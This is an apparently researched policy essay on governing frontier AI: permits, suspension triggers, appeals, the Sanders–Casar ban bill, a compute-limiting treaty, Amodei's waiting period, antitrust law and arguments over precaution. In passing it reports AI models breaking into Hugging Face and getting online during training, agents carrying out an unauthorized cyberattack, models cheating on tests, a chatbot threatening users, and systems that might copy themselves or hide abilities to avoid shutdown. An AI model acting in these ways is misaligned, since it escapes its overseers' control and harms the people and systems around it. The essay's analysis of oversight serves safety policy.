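Even a permit for internal deployment would not cover incidents during training and testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. On September 20, 2026, another OpenAI model got online during training because of a fault in the network filters, according to Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026). The available evidence differs by stage. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator could only check the containment, the security against theft and the developer's forecast of the model's abilities. Before internal deployment, it could examine the model itself and ask for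 a safety case. Pachocki would have developers let experts challenge the safety case by the model's first use. Before release, the regulator would also need to know how well the safeguards stop outsiders from misusing the model.

Requiring three permits per model could overwhelm a small agency. Anthropic's charts include new internal models from August, September and November 2026. If every review took two months, the second model would have arrived before the agency finished reviewing the first. The agency could exempt models that were only slightly more capable than one it had already approved. It would have to compare each new version with the last model it had approved after a review, because otherwise a company could make a large advance through many small, exempt steps.

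### What suspends a permit

A permit should also specify what would suspend it, because people under pressure to finish a project can explain away a warning. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff saw three sets of warning signs within six weeks and allowed testing to continue or resume each time.

OpenAI later showed that it could pause its work. On August 7, it announced that it was pausing parts of the development of its Astra model after internal tests showed that the model had crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). After the September incident, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models, and resumed training 11 days later. Both pauses followed clear events, a test result and an unauthorized connection, but OpenAI itself decided whether to pause and when to resume. Under a permit system,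 the developer would have to halt automatically after such an event, and someone outside the company would have to approve the restart.

A failed safeguard should count too, even if nobody has been harmed. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked a gap in one of its misuse filters for 11 months, as ai.rud.is reports. A safety case that relies on a filter no longer supports the permit while that filter is not working.

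Developers and outsiders may disagree about whether a trigger has occurred. METR thought it merely plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research, while Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought they had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in the company's policy. Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk, so readers could not easily judge for themselves. If a stop rule depends on a disputed estimate, it needs an independent person with full access to settle the question quickly.

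### Who reviews a refusal

A developer that is refused a permit, or loses one, should be able to challenge the decision. American drug companies can correct the problems that the Food and Drug Administration identifies and resubmit, or ask for a hearing. An AI regulator could likewise explain in writing which claim in the safety case failed, why it failed and what further evidence would help. Specialists who had no part in the first decision could hear technical appeals, and courts could settle disputes about the law.

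The standard a court uses to review a regulator's decision can reverse the burden of proof. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down a limit on workplace exposure because the regulator had not shown a significant risk. If an AI law let a court overturn a refusal to approve a system on the same ground, the developer would no longer have to prove safety. It could submit weak evidence, wait for a refusal and then make the government prove danger in court. Under a precautionary law, the court would instead decide whether the regulator could reasonably find the developer's evidence insufficient.

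If a model can stay in use during appeals, a company could finish building its successor before the last court rules. A suspension during the appeal would prevent this, but it would also prolong the effects of mistaken refusals, so appeals would need short deadlines. If only developers can appeal, no appeal will argue that the regulator was too lenient. People who would bear the risk could also have a right to challenge an approval.

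### Whether the burden amounts to a ban

Critics can object that nobody knows how to prove a frontier model safe, so requiring proof would amount to a ban. Much of the evidence supports them. METR found that even a 186-page report could not confidently rule out misalignment. No practical set of tests could show a failure rate of one in a billion, the threshold for airliners, so no company could comply if Congress adopted that threshold and accepted only test results.

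But a developer could also meet a threshold by showing that its model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low largely for this reason. A regulator that took the same view could have granted permits despite the weak evidence about alignment, and most smaller models would have passed easily. The burden of proof would not have stopped AI development in the summer of 2026.

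This argument gets weaker as models improve. Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, its developer has to rely on alignment and safeguards to show that it is safe, and the evidence for those is poorest. The permit requirement would then act as a ban until researchers found a better way to establish safety. Supporters can reply that this is the purpose of the system. It would stop only models whose danger nobody could rule out, and it would give companies the incentive Sachs values, to research risks. That reply is much less persuasive if nobody can specify what evidence would be enough, because a company could then spend billions of dollars on safety without getting any closer to a permit.

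The regulator could also fail in the opposite way, by coming to approve every application. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) says that a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a limit on a measurable quantity. A small agency that receives hundreds of pages from the people who know the model best may struggle to find a flaw in the safety case. The regulator could reduce this danger by adding requirements that an inspector can check directly, such as a shutdown drill, and by hearing from outside evaluators whose reports the developer cannot veto.

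## Bans, pauses and waiting periods

Some proposals would stop or slow a whole class of AI work instead of deciding about one model at a time, as a permit office does. They range from a treaty that could last for decades to a company's decision to delay the start of a training run by six weeks.

| Instrument | What it forbids | For how long | Who can lift it | How anyone checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
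| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill: ban | Superintelligence and systems with certain dangerous abilities | Permanently | Congress | A new federal department |
| Sanders–Casar bill: pause | Training or changing models that used at least 10²⁵ operations | Until the department has staff and rules | The department | The same department |
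| Draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and some AI research | Possibly decades | A council led by the United States and China | Chip tracking and resident inspectors |
| Amodei's waiting period | Using a powerful new model to build its successor | 60 to 90 days | It expires by itself | Independent evaluators inside companies |
| A company's own delay | Whatever the company chooses | As long as it chooses | The company | Mostly the company's word |

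### A ban with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep the system under control, and "strong public buy-in". The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as people who rarely agree on politics, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

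The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, said that the statement was only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. The statement works like a strong precautionary rule, since it would forbid development until someone shows that it is safe. But it also requires public consent, which the Wingspread statement does not.

The statement does not say who would certify either condition. A government could ask its national academy of sciences to judge the scientific one, or join other governments in setting up an international panel like the one that reviews climate research. The panel would have to decide who counts as an expert, which would be awkward because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them. It would also have to decide how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows. Its members would have to agree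 about a system that nobody had built, whereas climate scientists can take measurements of the planet.

People in the field are not close to agreement on the risks of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. In it, 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI that outperforms humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

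In a Future of Life Institute poll of Americans, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll does not show that, because a person can want regulation and still want the United States to develop superintelligence first.

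A poll also records what people think before they have studied the question, whereas the Cambridge review board spent four months studying its question. A referendum or legislative vote would carry more authority, but only within one country. The statement does not specify which country's public must agree, although a permanent loss of control would affect every country.

Requiring both conditions gives scientists and the public each a veto. Voters could keep the ban on a system that scientists considered safe, which is a familiar kind of democratic choice. The reverse case is harder, because an elected government that wanted to go ahead when scientists did not agree would have to defer to people nobody elected or abandon the precaution.

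### A permanent ban in national law

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and introduced it three weeks later. The act sets no condition for ending the ban, so Congress would have to pass another law to permit superintelligence even if every scientist came to think it safe. Sanders had earlier quoted the Statement on Superintelligence in a bill to halt construction of data centers (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *AI Data Center Moratorium*).

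The bill's definition of superintelligence changed between its announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released on September 3, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The press release of September 23, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The bill itself refers to most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions separately cover any AI capable of disempowering humanity.

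The newer wording is narrower, but neither summary specifies which humans to compare the AI with. Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 cognitive tasks. The model does better than a typical adult on 70 and equally well on 10. It does better than the best human specialist in each task on 15 and equally well on 15.

| Compared with | September 3: matches or exceeds | September 23: exceeds |
|---|---|---|
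| A typical adult | 80 tasks, so banned | 70 tasks, so banned |
| The best specialists | 30 tasks, so arguable | 15 tasks, so allowed |

The choice of comparison matters at least as much as the change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds". The Statement on Superintelligence avoids the problem by covering only AI that outperforms all humans, which would exempt this model.

The same difficulty arises with real models. A prosecutor could plausibly have argued that the models' work in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity already covered a "broad range" of tasks, so the September 3 wording might have outlawed products on sale that day. The case would be weaker under the later wording, and would depend on the list of tasks and on how a court treated unreliable success. Models sometimes cheat on difficult tests, and it is unclear whether a model that cheats has exceeded human performance. The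 disempowerment test probably does not cover the models of mid-2026, because METR attributed their low risk of catastrophe mainly to their limited capabilities.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a less prominent provision that would affect existing models more directly. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, and reports that the ban extends to owning or funding such systems.

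OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorized cyberattack in July 2026, and almost any language model can deceive someone, so the clause, read literally, might cover most frontier models. The sponsors seem to intend something milder. Under the September 3 summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model if it corrected the problem. But developers could face prison, and the published summaries do not define how much deception is too much.

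### A pause without an end date

The bill's pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the bill generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the California and New York laws. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Models that were already public could apparently stay in use. On this description, a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a public model could withdraw the model but not retrain it to fix the flaw. A narrow exception for safety repairs would solve this problem.

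The secretary of the new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, which addresses the weakness of a fixed one. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the threshold would have to fall to about 10²⁴ operations within two years.

The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Neither has a set date, so the length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress provided money and the president filled posts. A president who wanted no AI development could prolong the pause by leaving the department short of staff, while one who wanted it over could fill the posts in months and approve weak rules. Congress could limit both risks by setting a deadline for the rules and listing what they must contain.

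Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before development and get approval before releasing the AI to the public. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the department could inspect models, order a company to disconnect one from the internet, and have one disabled. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and other employees could lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. A company could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains would force it to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

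Penalties this severe make vague definitions more harmful. Lawyers would probably tell a company to stay far below any limit that was unclear, which would extend the ban in practice. Supporters of strong precaution might welcome the wider ban, but Congress would not have voted for it.

Some people who share the sponsors' worries rejected the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written on the day of the announcement, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, does want an AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting several years. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". But several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher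 Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The bill had little chance of passing the Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and on the first day of the new session Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor, called for a pause and a ban. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. They would also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence".

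### A treaty that counts chips

A national ban binds only one country's developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their draft treaty would therefore start with the United States and China, which would press other countries to join. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction.

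The treaty would regulate new training runs by size:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, nobody could train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval and would train under monitoring.
- Below 10²² operations, a developer could train freely.

Scher and colleagues estimate that training two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about four and five times as much computation, respectively, as the treaty's upper limit. Both models would fall below the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI, so for some time the strongest models in use would be ones that nobody could legally train again.

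A limit on computation is useless if developers can train in secret. The treaty therefore relies on the fact that frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. Governments would trace them through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitors for the chips.

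The chip limit supports the training limits by slowing down unmonitored training. An H100 running at half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would need much longer to break the outright ban. Several hidden clusters working together could break the ban sooner.

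Better algorithms would weaken these limits too. The draft therefore prohibits some research on AI algorithms. This is the hardest part to enforce, because a researcher can work out a better training method on paper, which is harder for inspectors to detect than chips. Scher and colleagues point to existing government restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but those fields mostly require rare materials, and AI research requires much less.

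An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and the parties could change the thresholds later. Scher and colleagues favor a small council because it could act quickly. But most of the world's people would have no representative in the decision to resume, and one of the two deciding governments, China's, does not face competitive elections. National legislatures could still demand a vote before their own country accepted a higher threshold.

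The treaty solves part of the consistency problem that a halt in one country faces under Steel's test. If every country stops and can verify that the others have stopped, a less careful rival cannot simply take the lead. The remaining dangers are a secret project and authoritarian governments misusing monitoring powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the second danger but consider it smaller under the treaty than on the present course. They also accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead, and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

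They expect the halt to last until the critical problems of alignment are solved, which could take decades. Bostrom's basic timing model, which counts only people now alive, would rarely support such a long wait. The case for waiting that long is much stronger for anyone who gives future generations equal weight.

### Amodei's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects both a ban and a general pause. In an essay of November 30, 2026, he proposed rules on testing and outside evaluators, and a waiting period before companies use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Common Dreams reports that this period could last 60 to 90 days. The wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement but still allow it to continue.

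The effect of a waiting period depends on how fast development is. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build a new model with the help of the last one. A 60-day wait lengthens the cycle to 180 days and slows progress by a third. If AI later does most of the research and the same work takes only 10 days, the cycle lasts 70 days with the wait, so progress is 86 percent slower. However fast the research becomes, a company could complete only about six generations a year with a 60-day wait, or four with a 90-day wait. The rule therefore has a mild effect at present but would slow progress much more in the situation Amodei fears.

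But the rule does not limit how much better each generation can be. Companies might respond by making fewer and larger advances, which evaluators would find harder to assess. They could also keep using an older model to prepare the next training run during the wait. Legislators would have to define which models are powerful enough for the rule to cover, and the problem of many small steps would return.

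Unlike a permit, the waiting period would end whether or not anyone had learned that the model was safe. In the worked example, waiting was worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of disaster, and 90 days of inactivity would not, so the value of the wait depends on what people do with the time. Amodei's separate proposals for safety thresholds and government power to block a model are meant to add the safety test that the waiting period lacks.

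Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, considers the waiting periods too short. Yoon argues that Amodei's rules would still let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement and would not prevent a dramatic acceleration. Four to six generations a year could mean far faster progress than today's if each one were a large advance. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, oppose any case-by-case judgment of models. They say nobody can reliably determine what a model might do later, so companies could continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

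Any compulsory wait conflicts with the Trump administration's position. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects what it calls overly burdensome regulation and rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Critics of stricter rules also fear a loss of American competitiveness. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery will also object that people die during each wait. These objections are weaker against a 60-day wait than against a decades-long halt, but the waits would add up because the rule would apply to each powerful new model.

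Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", citing, among other reasons, the benefits of AI, the danger that authoritarian states would build it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi points out that Amodei does not explain how the company would know when to stop, and asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would, his disagreement with MIRI is mainly about whether a treaty is achievable; otherwise, they disagree about the danger itself.

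### What companies do without a law

Well before 2026, developers had promised to stop under certain conditions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes a 2023 commitment by Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of its models if they outgrew its safeguards, and similar promises by Meta and OpenAI. The office complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had announced on August 7 that it was partially pausing development of its Astra model. But each company decides for itself whether its conditions for stopping have been met.

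Many of their employees wanted a stronger arrangement and appealed to the US government in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. The letter did not bind the signatories' employers.

In November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The postponement could be so much shorter than the delay because Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model, while its competitors were free to carry on and its own researchers could continue with smaller experiments. The estimate measures only the effect of the delay. If six weeks of work makes the model harder to steal or easier to control, the benefit could be much larger than a postponement of two to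 three days suggests.

Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due for release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Users had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. Shelving the release kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public but did not by itself prevent OpenAI from using the model internally.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Companies could avoid this by slowing down together, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to delay their products could be one. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders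 amounted to an illegal agreement.

The subscribers would have to show that the companies had an agreement, because companies may lawfully reach the same decision separately. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may jointly ask the government for laws that restrict competition. Public appeals for a compulsory slowdown are therefore fairly safe, but a private understanding that one company will wait if another does would be much riskier.

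Good intentions might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability if they agree to a joint delay. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense, holding that the engineers could not justify the restraint by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish a shared safety standard from an agreement to sell less, but a joint delay would resemble the latter.

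Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. A waiver would reduce the legal risk, but it would also let a few companies negotiate the pace of AI development among themselves, and they might use the same meetings to protect their profits. If Congress required every developer to wait, the companies would not need an agreement, and voters would know to blame Congress if the wait was too long or too short.

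## Arguments for and against precaution with frontier AI

Congress could remove AI companies' antitrust problem by ordering all of them to wait, but it would need a good reason to do so. Supporters of precaution argue that a catastrophe might be permanent, that many researchers take the danger seriously, and that the people at risk never agreed to it. Opponents answer that caution also harms people. Several of their objections are much stronger against a long halt than against a requirement to test models and report accidents.

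### Harm that nobody could undo

Most safety rules follow accidents. Investigators study a plane crash, manufacturers change the design, and later flights are safer. If people permanently lost control of AI, they could no longer make this kind of correction. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that humanity may get only one chance. They reject the common suggestion that someone could unplug a dangerous system. It might copy itself to other machines or hide its abilities, and switching it off could also be a disaster if power grids and banks depended on it.

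Price (2023), a philosopher, argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that even a very improbable risk deserves attention if the damage would be great enough. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Price concludes that dismissing the danger of extinction requires much stronger evidence than investigating it.

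The argument from irreversibility concerns which risks to take seriously, and it does not show that any particular precaution would help. Delay can also do permanent harm, since a late cure cannot help people who have already died. Irreversibility is therefore a better argument for precautions that keep options open, such as a reliable means of shutdown, than for a halt of many years.

Supporters of early action add that proof may arrive only with the disaster. In 1991, when climate science was less settled, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, Robert van Lierop, explained why small island states could not wait for certainty: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom they quote, would instead postpone regulation until regulators know more. Early rules can miss their target, as the threshold of 10²⁶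 operations did in 2026.

McGinnis's advice is sound if warnings come in time and people act on them. A warning came in the summer of 2026, well short of a catastrophe, but only after OpenAI's staff had let testing continue despite three earlier sets of signs. Hiring inspectors and setting up reporting systems and shutdown procedures also takes time, so a government can reasonably start before it has proof, even if it saves its strictest rules until the evidence is stronger.

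### What AI researchers expect

The best-known figures on expert opinion come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed the field in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI research venues, and 2,778 answered, a response rate of about 15 percent. It offered payment and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people worried about extinction.

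Respondents to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* considered how machines that outperform people at every task would affect humanity in the long run. They divided 100 percent among five outcomes, with the results below.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
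| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

On average, respondents assigned a 52 percent probability to good outcomes and 27 percent to bad ones. The mean for the worst outcome is well above the median because a minority gave much higher estimates. The median estimates were 5 or 10 percent on three differently worded questions about extinction or a permanent loss of human power. In a separate 2022 survey that Druzin and colleagues cite, more than a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war.

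Frightened researchers may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts tested this by looking only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and their median was also 5 percent. About 95 percent of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because the questions about extinction annoyed them.

The AI Impacts survey has other weaknesses that are harder to fix. People who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting, and some may say "5 percent" when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts itself treats the answers as rough estimates. The answers also date from 2023, before companies had anything like the agents of 2026. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complain that speculation about the future distracts people from present harms such as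 discrimination and lost privacy. Price replies that regulators can deal with both, and that decisions about present systems will limit later choices.

The survey refutes the claim that only a fringe is worried, but it cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, and it does not supply the plausible mechanism that Steel's version of the principle requires.

### People who have not agreed to the risk

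Nobody has asked most of the world's people whether they accept the risks of frontier AI, although a permanent loss of control would affect them all. Bostrom's comparison of developing superintelligence to risky surgery fits badly because a patient consents to a risk to their own body, whereas a company that launched a superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including people who had refused it.

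Requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because any one person could then veto any project. It would also rule out most precautions, since patients who need new drugs have not agreed to wait for them. Societies usually let a legitimate authority settle such conflicts. In Cambridge, the City Council did so after its review board had questioned both sides. The argument from consent therefore shows that a company should not decide alone, but leaves open how cautious the decision should be. Even when a legislature decides, foreigners and future generations have no vote.

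### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI's existential risk. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI do not address human extinction directly, so the argument relies on two older sources of law.

Druzin and colleagues consider the precautionary principle a general principle of international law. Treaties on climate, the oceans, biodiversity and chemicals include it, and a World Trade Organization agreement lets governments take provisional health measures when the science is insufficient. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to due diligence, the duty of states to take reasonable care. It held that countries sponsoring seabed mining have this duty even when the science is incomplete, as long as there are "plausible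 indications of potential risks".

The other source is the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects. The UN committee that monitors the covenant advised in 2019 that states must exercise due diligence against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, and endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental threats. The European Court of Human Rights has held that governments must regulate activities that could threaten life, such as operating a waste site close to homes. Human rights law does not bind companies directly, but it can require a state to control their conduct, including conduct that harms people abroad.

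Druzin and colleagues conclude from these sources that states must assess the threat from AI and create laws and agencies to supervise its development, but they leave the content of those laws open. They emphasize human rights partly because existing courts and committees can hear complaints.

Their own footnotes record serious doubts about the principle's legal status. A WTO panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized the precautionary principle as a general rule. The scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. Even the 2011 seabed opinion referred only to "a trend" toward making precaution part of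 customary law.

The human rights argument has gaps too. When a particular person is in danger, the European Court asks whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk". Druzin and colleagues also cite a 2022 UN committee decision on rising seas that might threaten islanders in 10 to 15 years, but the committee found no breach of the right to life. Its decisions do not bind states as a court's judgment would. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, ratified the covenant but declared that its main articles are not directly enforceable in American courts.

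None of the rulings cited in the argument concerns AI. A court might one day accept the argument, but no international court has clearly laid down a rule that a government breaks by ignoring the extinction risk today. The principle is more useful as a defense. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the WTO's appeal judges held that a government setting health policy may rely on the views of a respected minority of scientists. A country that restricted imports of AI systems on safety grounds could cite that ruling if a trading partner complained.

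### The dispute over evidence

Opponents of early regulation often argue that the danger is speculative. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call attempts to estimate its probability "not meaningful" because there is no past data to check them against. They favor making society more resilient, so that it can better withstand failures and recover from them. For example, a government might help hospitals keep working when their computers fail.

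This is a good objection to treating a figure such as 5 percent as a measurement. It is weaker against the precautionary principle, which is meant for dangers of unknown probability and, in its Rio form, does not require a numerical estimate. If the estimates are meaningless, critics cannot call the risk small either. AI Impacts adds that governments cannot avoid guessing, because leaving a technology alone also depends on a guess about its risks. Resilience would help with most AI accidents, and many of the measures it calls for are themselves precautions. But it would help little with a permanent loss of control, from which society by definition could not recover.

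Others accept that AI may be dangerous but want stronger evidence before governments impose costly rules. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a safety bill for frontier models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before lawmakers adopt "highly committal" policy. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to first understand how much more dangerous AI is than existing computer systems.

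Casper and colleagues reply that setting the standard of evidence too high can prevent people from getting that evidence. Developers decide what to publish, and Microsoft, for instance, never released a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study harms that are easy to measure more than those that are not, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster before it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Price recalls that NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, while its engineers thought the risk was about one in 100.

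The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and Casper and colleagues warn that the same could happen with AI. They complain that the Bommasani article did not disclose five authors' ties to for-profit companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces the missing information. Without such a rule, a company may avoid writing down what could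 go wrong because the documents could later be used against it in a lawsuit.

They list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports, documented shutdown procedures and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of them and the United States only one, a government AI safety institute.

Companies may fear that such measures will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. The two sides are fairly close. Bommasani and colleagues also support a registry and incident reporting, but do not specify what role regulators should play. The two sides disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to take part and how much evidence a substantive rule should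 require.

Most of the other objections to precaution also depend on which kind of rule a government has in mind.

| Objection | Against duties to test and report | Against permits, bans and long halts |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is speculative | Weak, because the duties produce evidence | Serious |
| People lose the benefits of AI | Weak unless testing delays useful products | Serious, and more so the longer the delay |
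| Developers should be innocent until proven guilty | Very weak | Serious for harms that courts can repair |
| Large companies gain | Moderate if the duties cover small developers | Serious |
| China takes the lead | Weak | Serious if one country acts alone |
| Safety makes the eventual failure larger | Serious if the duties let development go further | Weak if the halt lasts |

### The benefits that people would lose

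Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin made an early economic case against precaution in *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). According to ITIF, the technology policy think tank that published their report, they argue that precautionary rules make AI slower and more expensive to develop and reduce its quality, which leaves the public with weaker economic growth, higher prices and fewer social benefits. Their objection is that precaution does too much economic and social harm, whereas the paralysis objection is that the principle contradicts itself.

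The worst consequence of delaying frontier AI would be lost lives. Suppose that AI will eventually make medicine good enough to prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 170,000 daily deaths, and that any delay in frontier development delays the medicine equally. A six-week delay would then result in about 700,000 preventable deaths, and a ten-year halt in about 62 million. Politicians can easily overlook these deaths, because nobody can tell which patients a missing drug would have saved.

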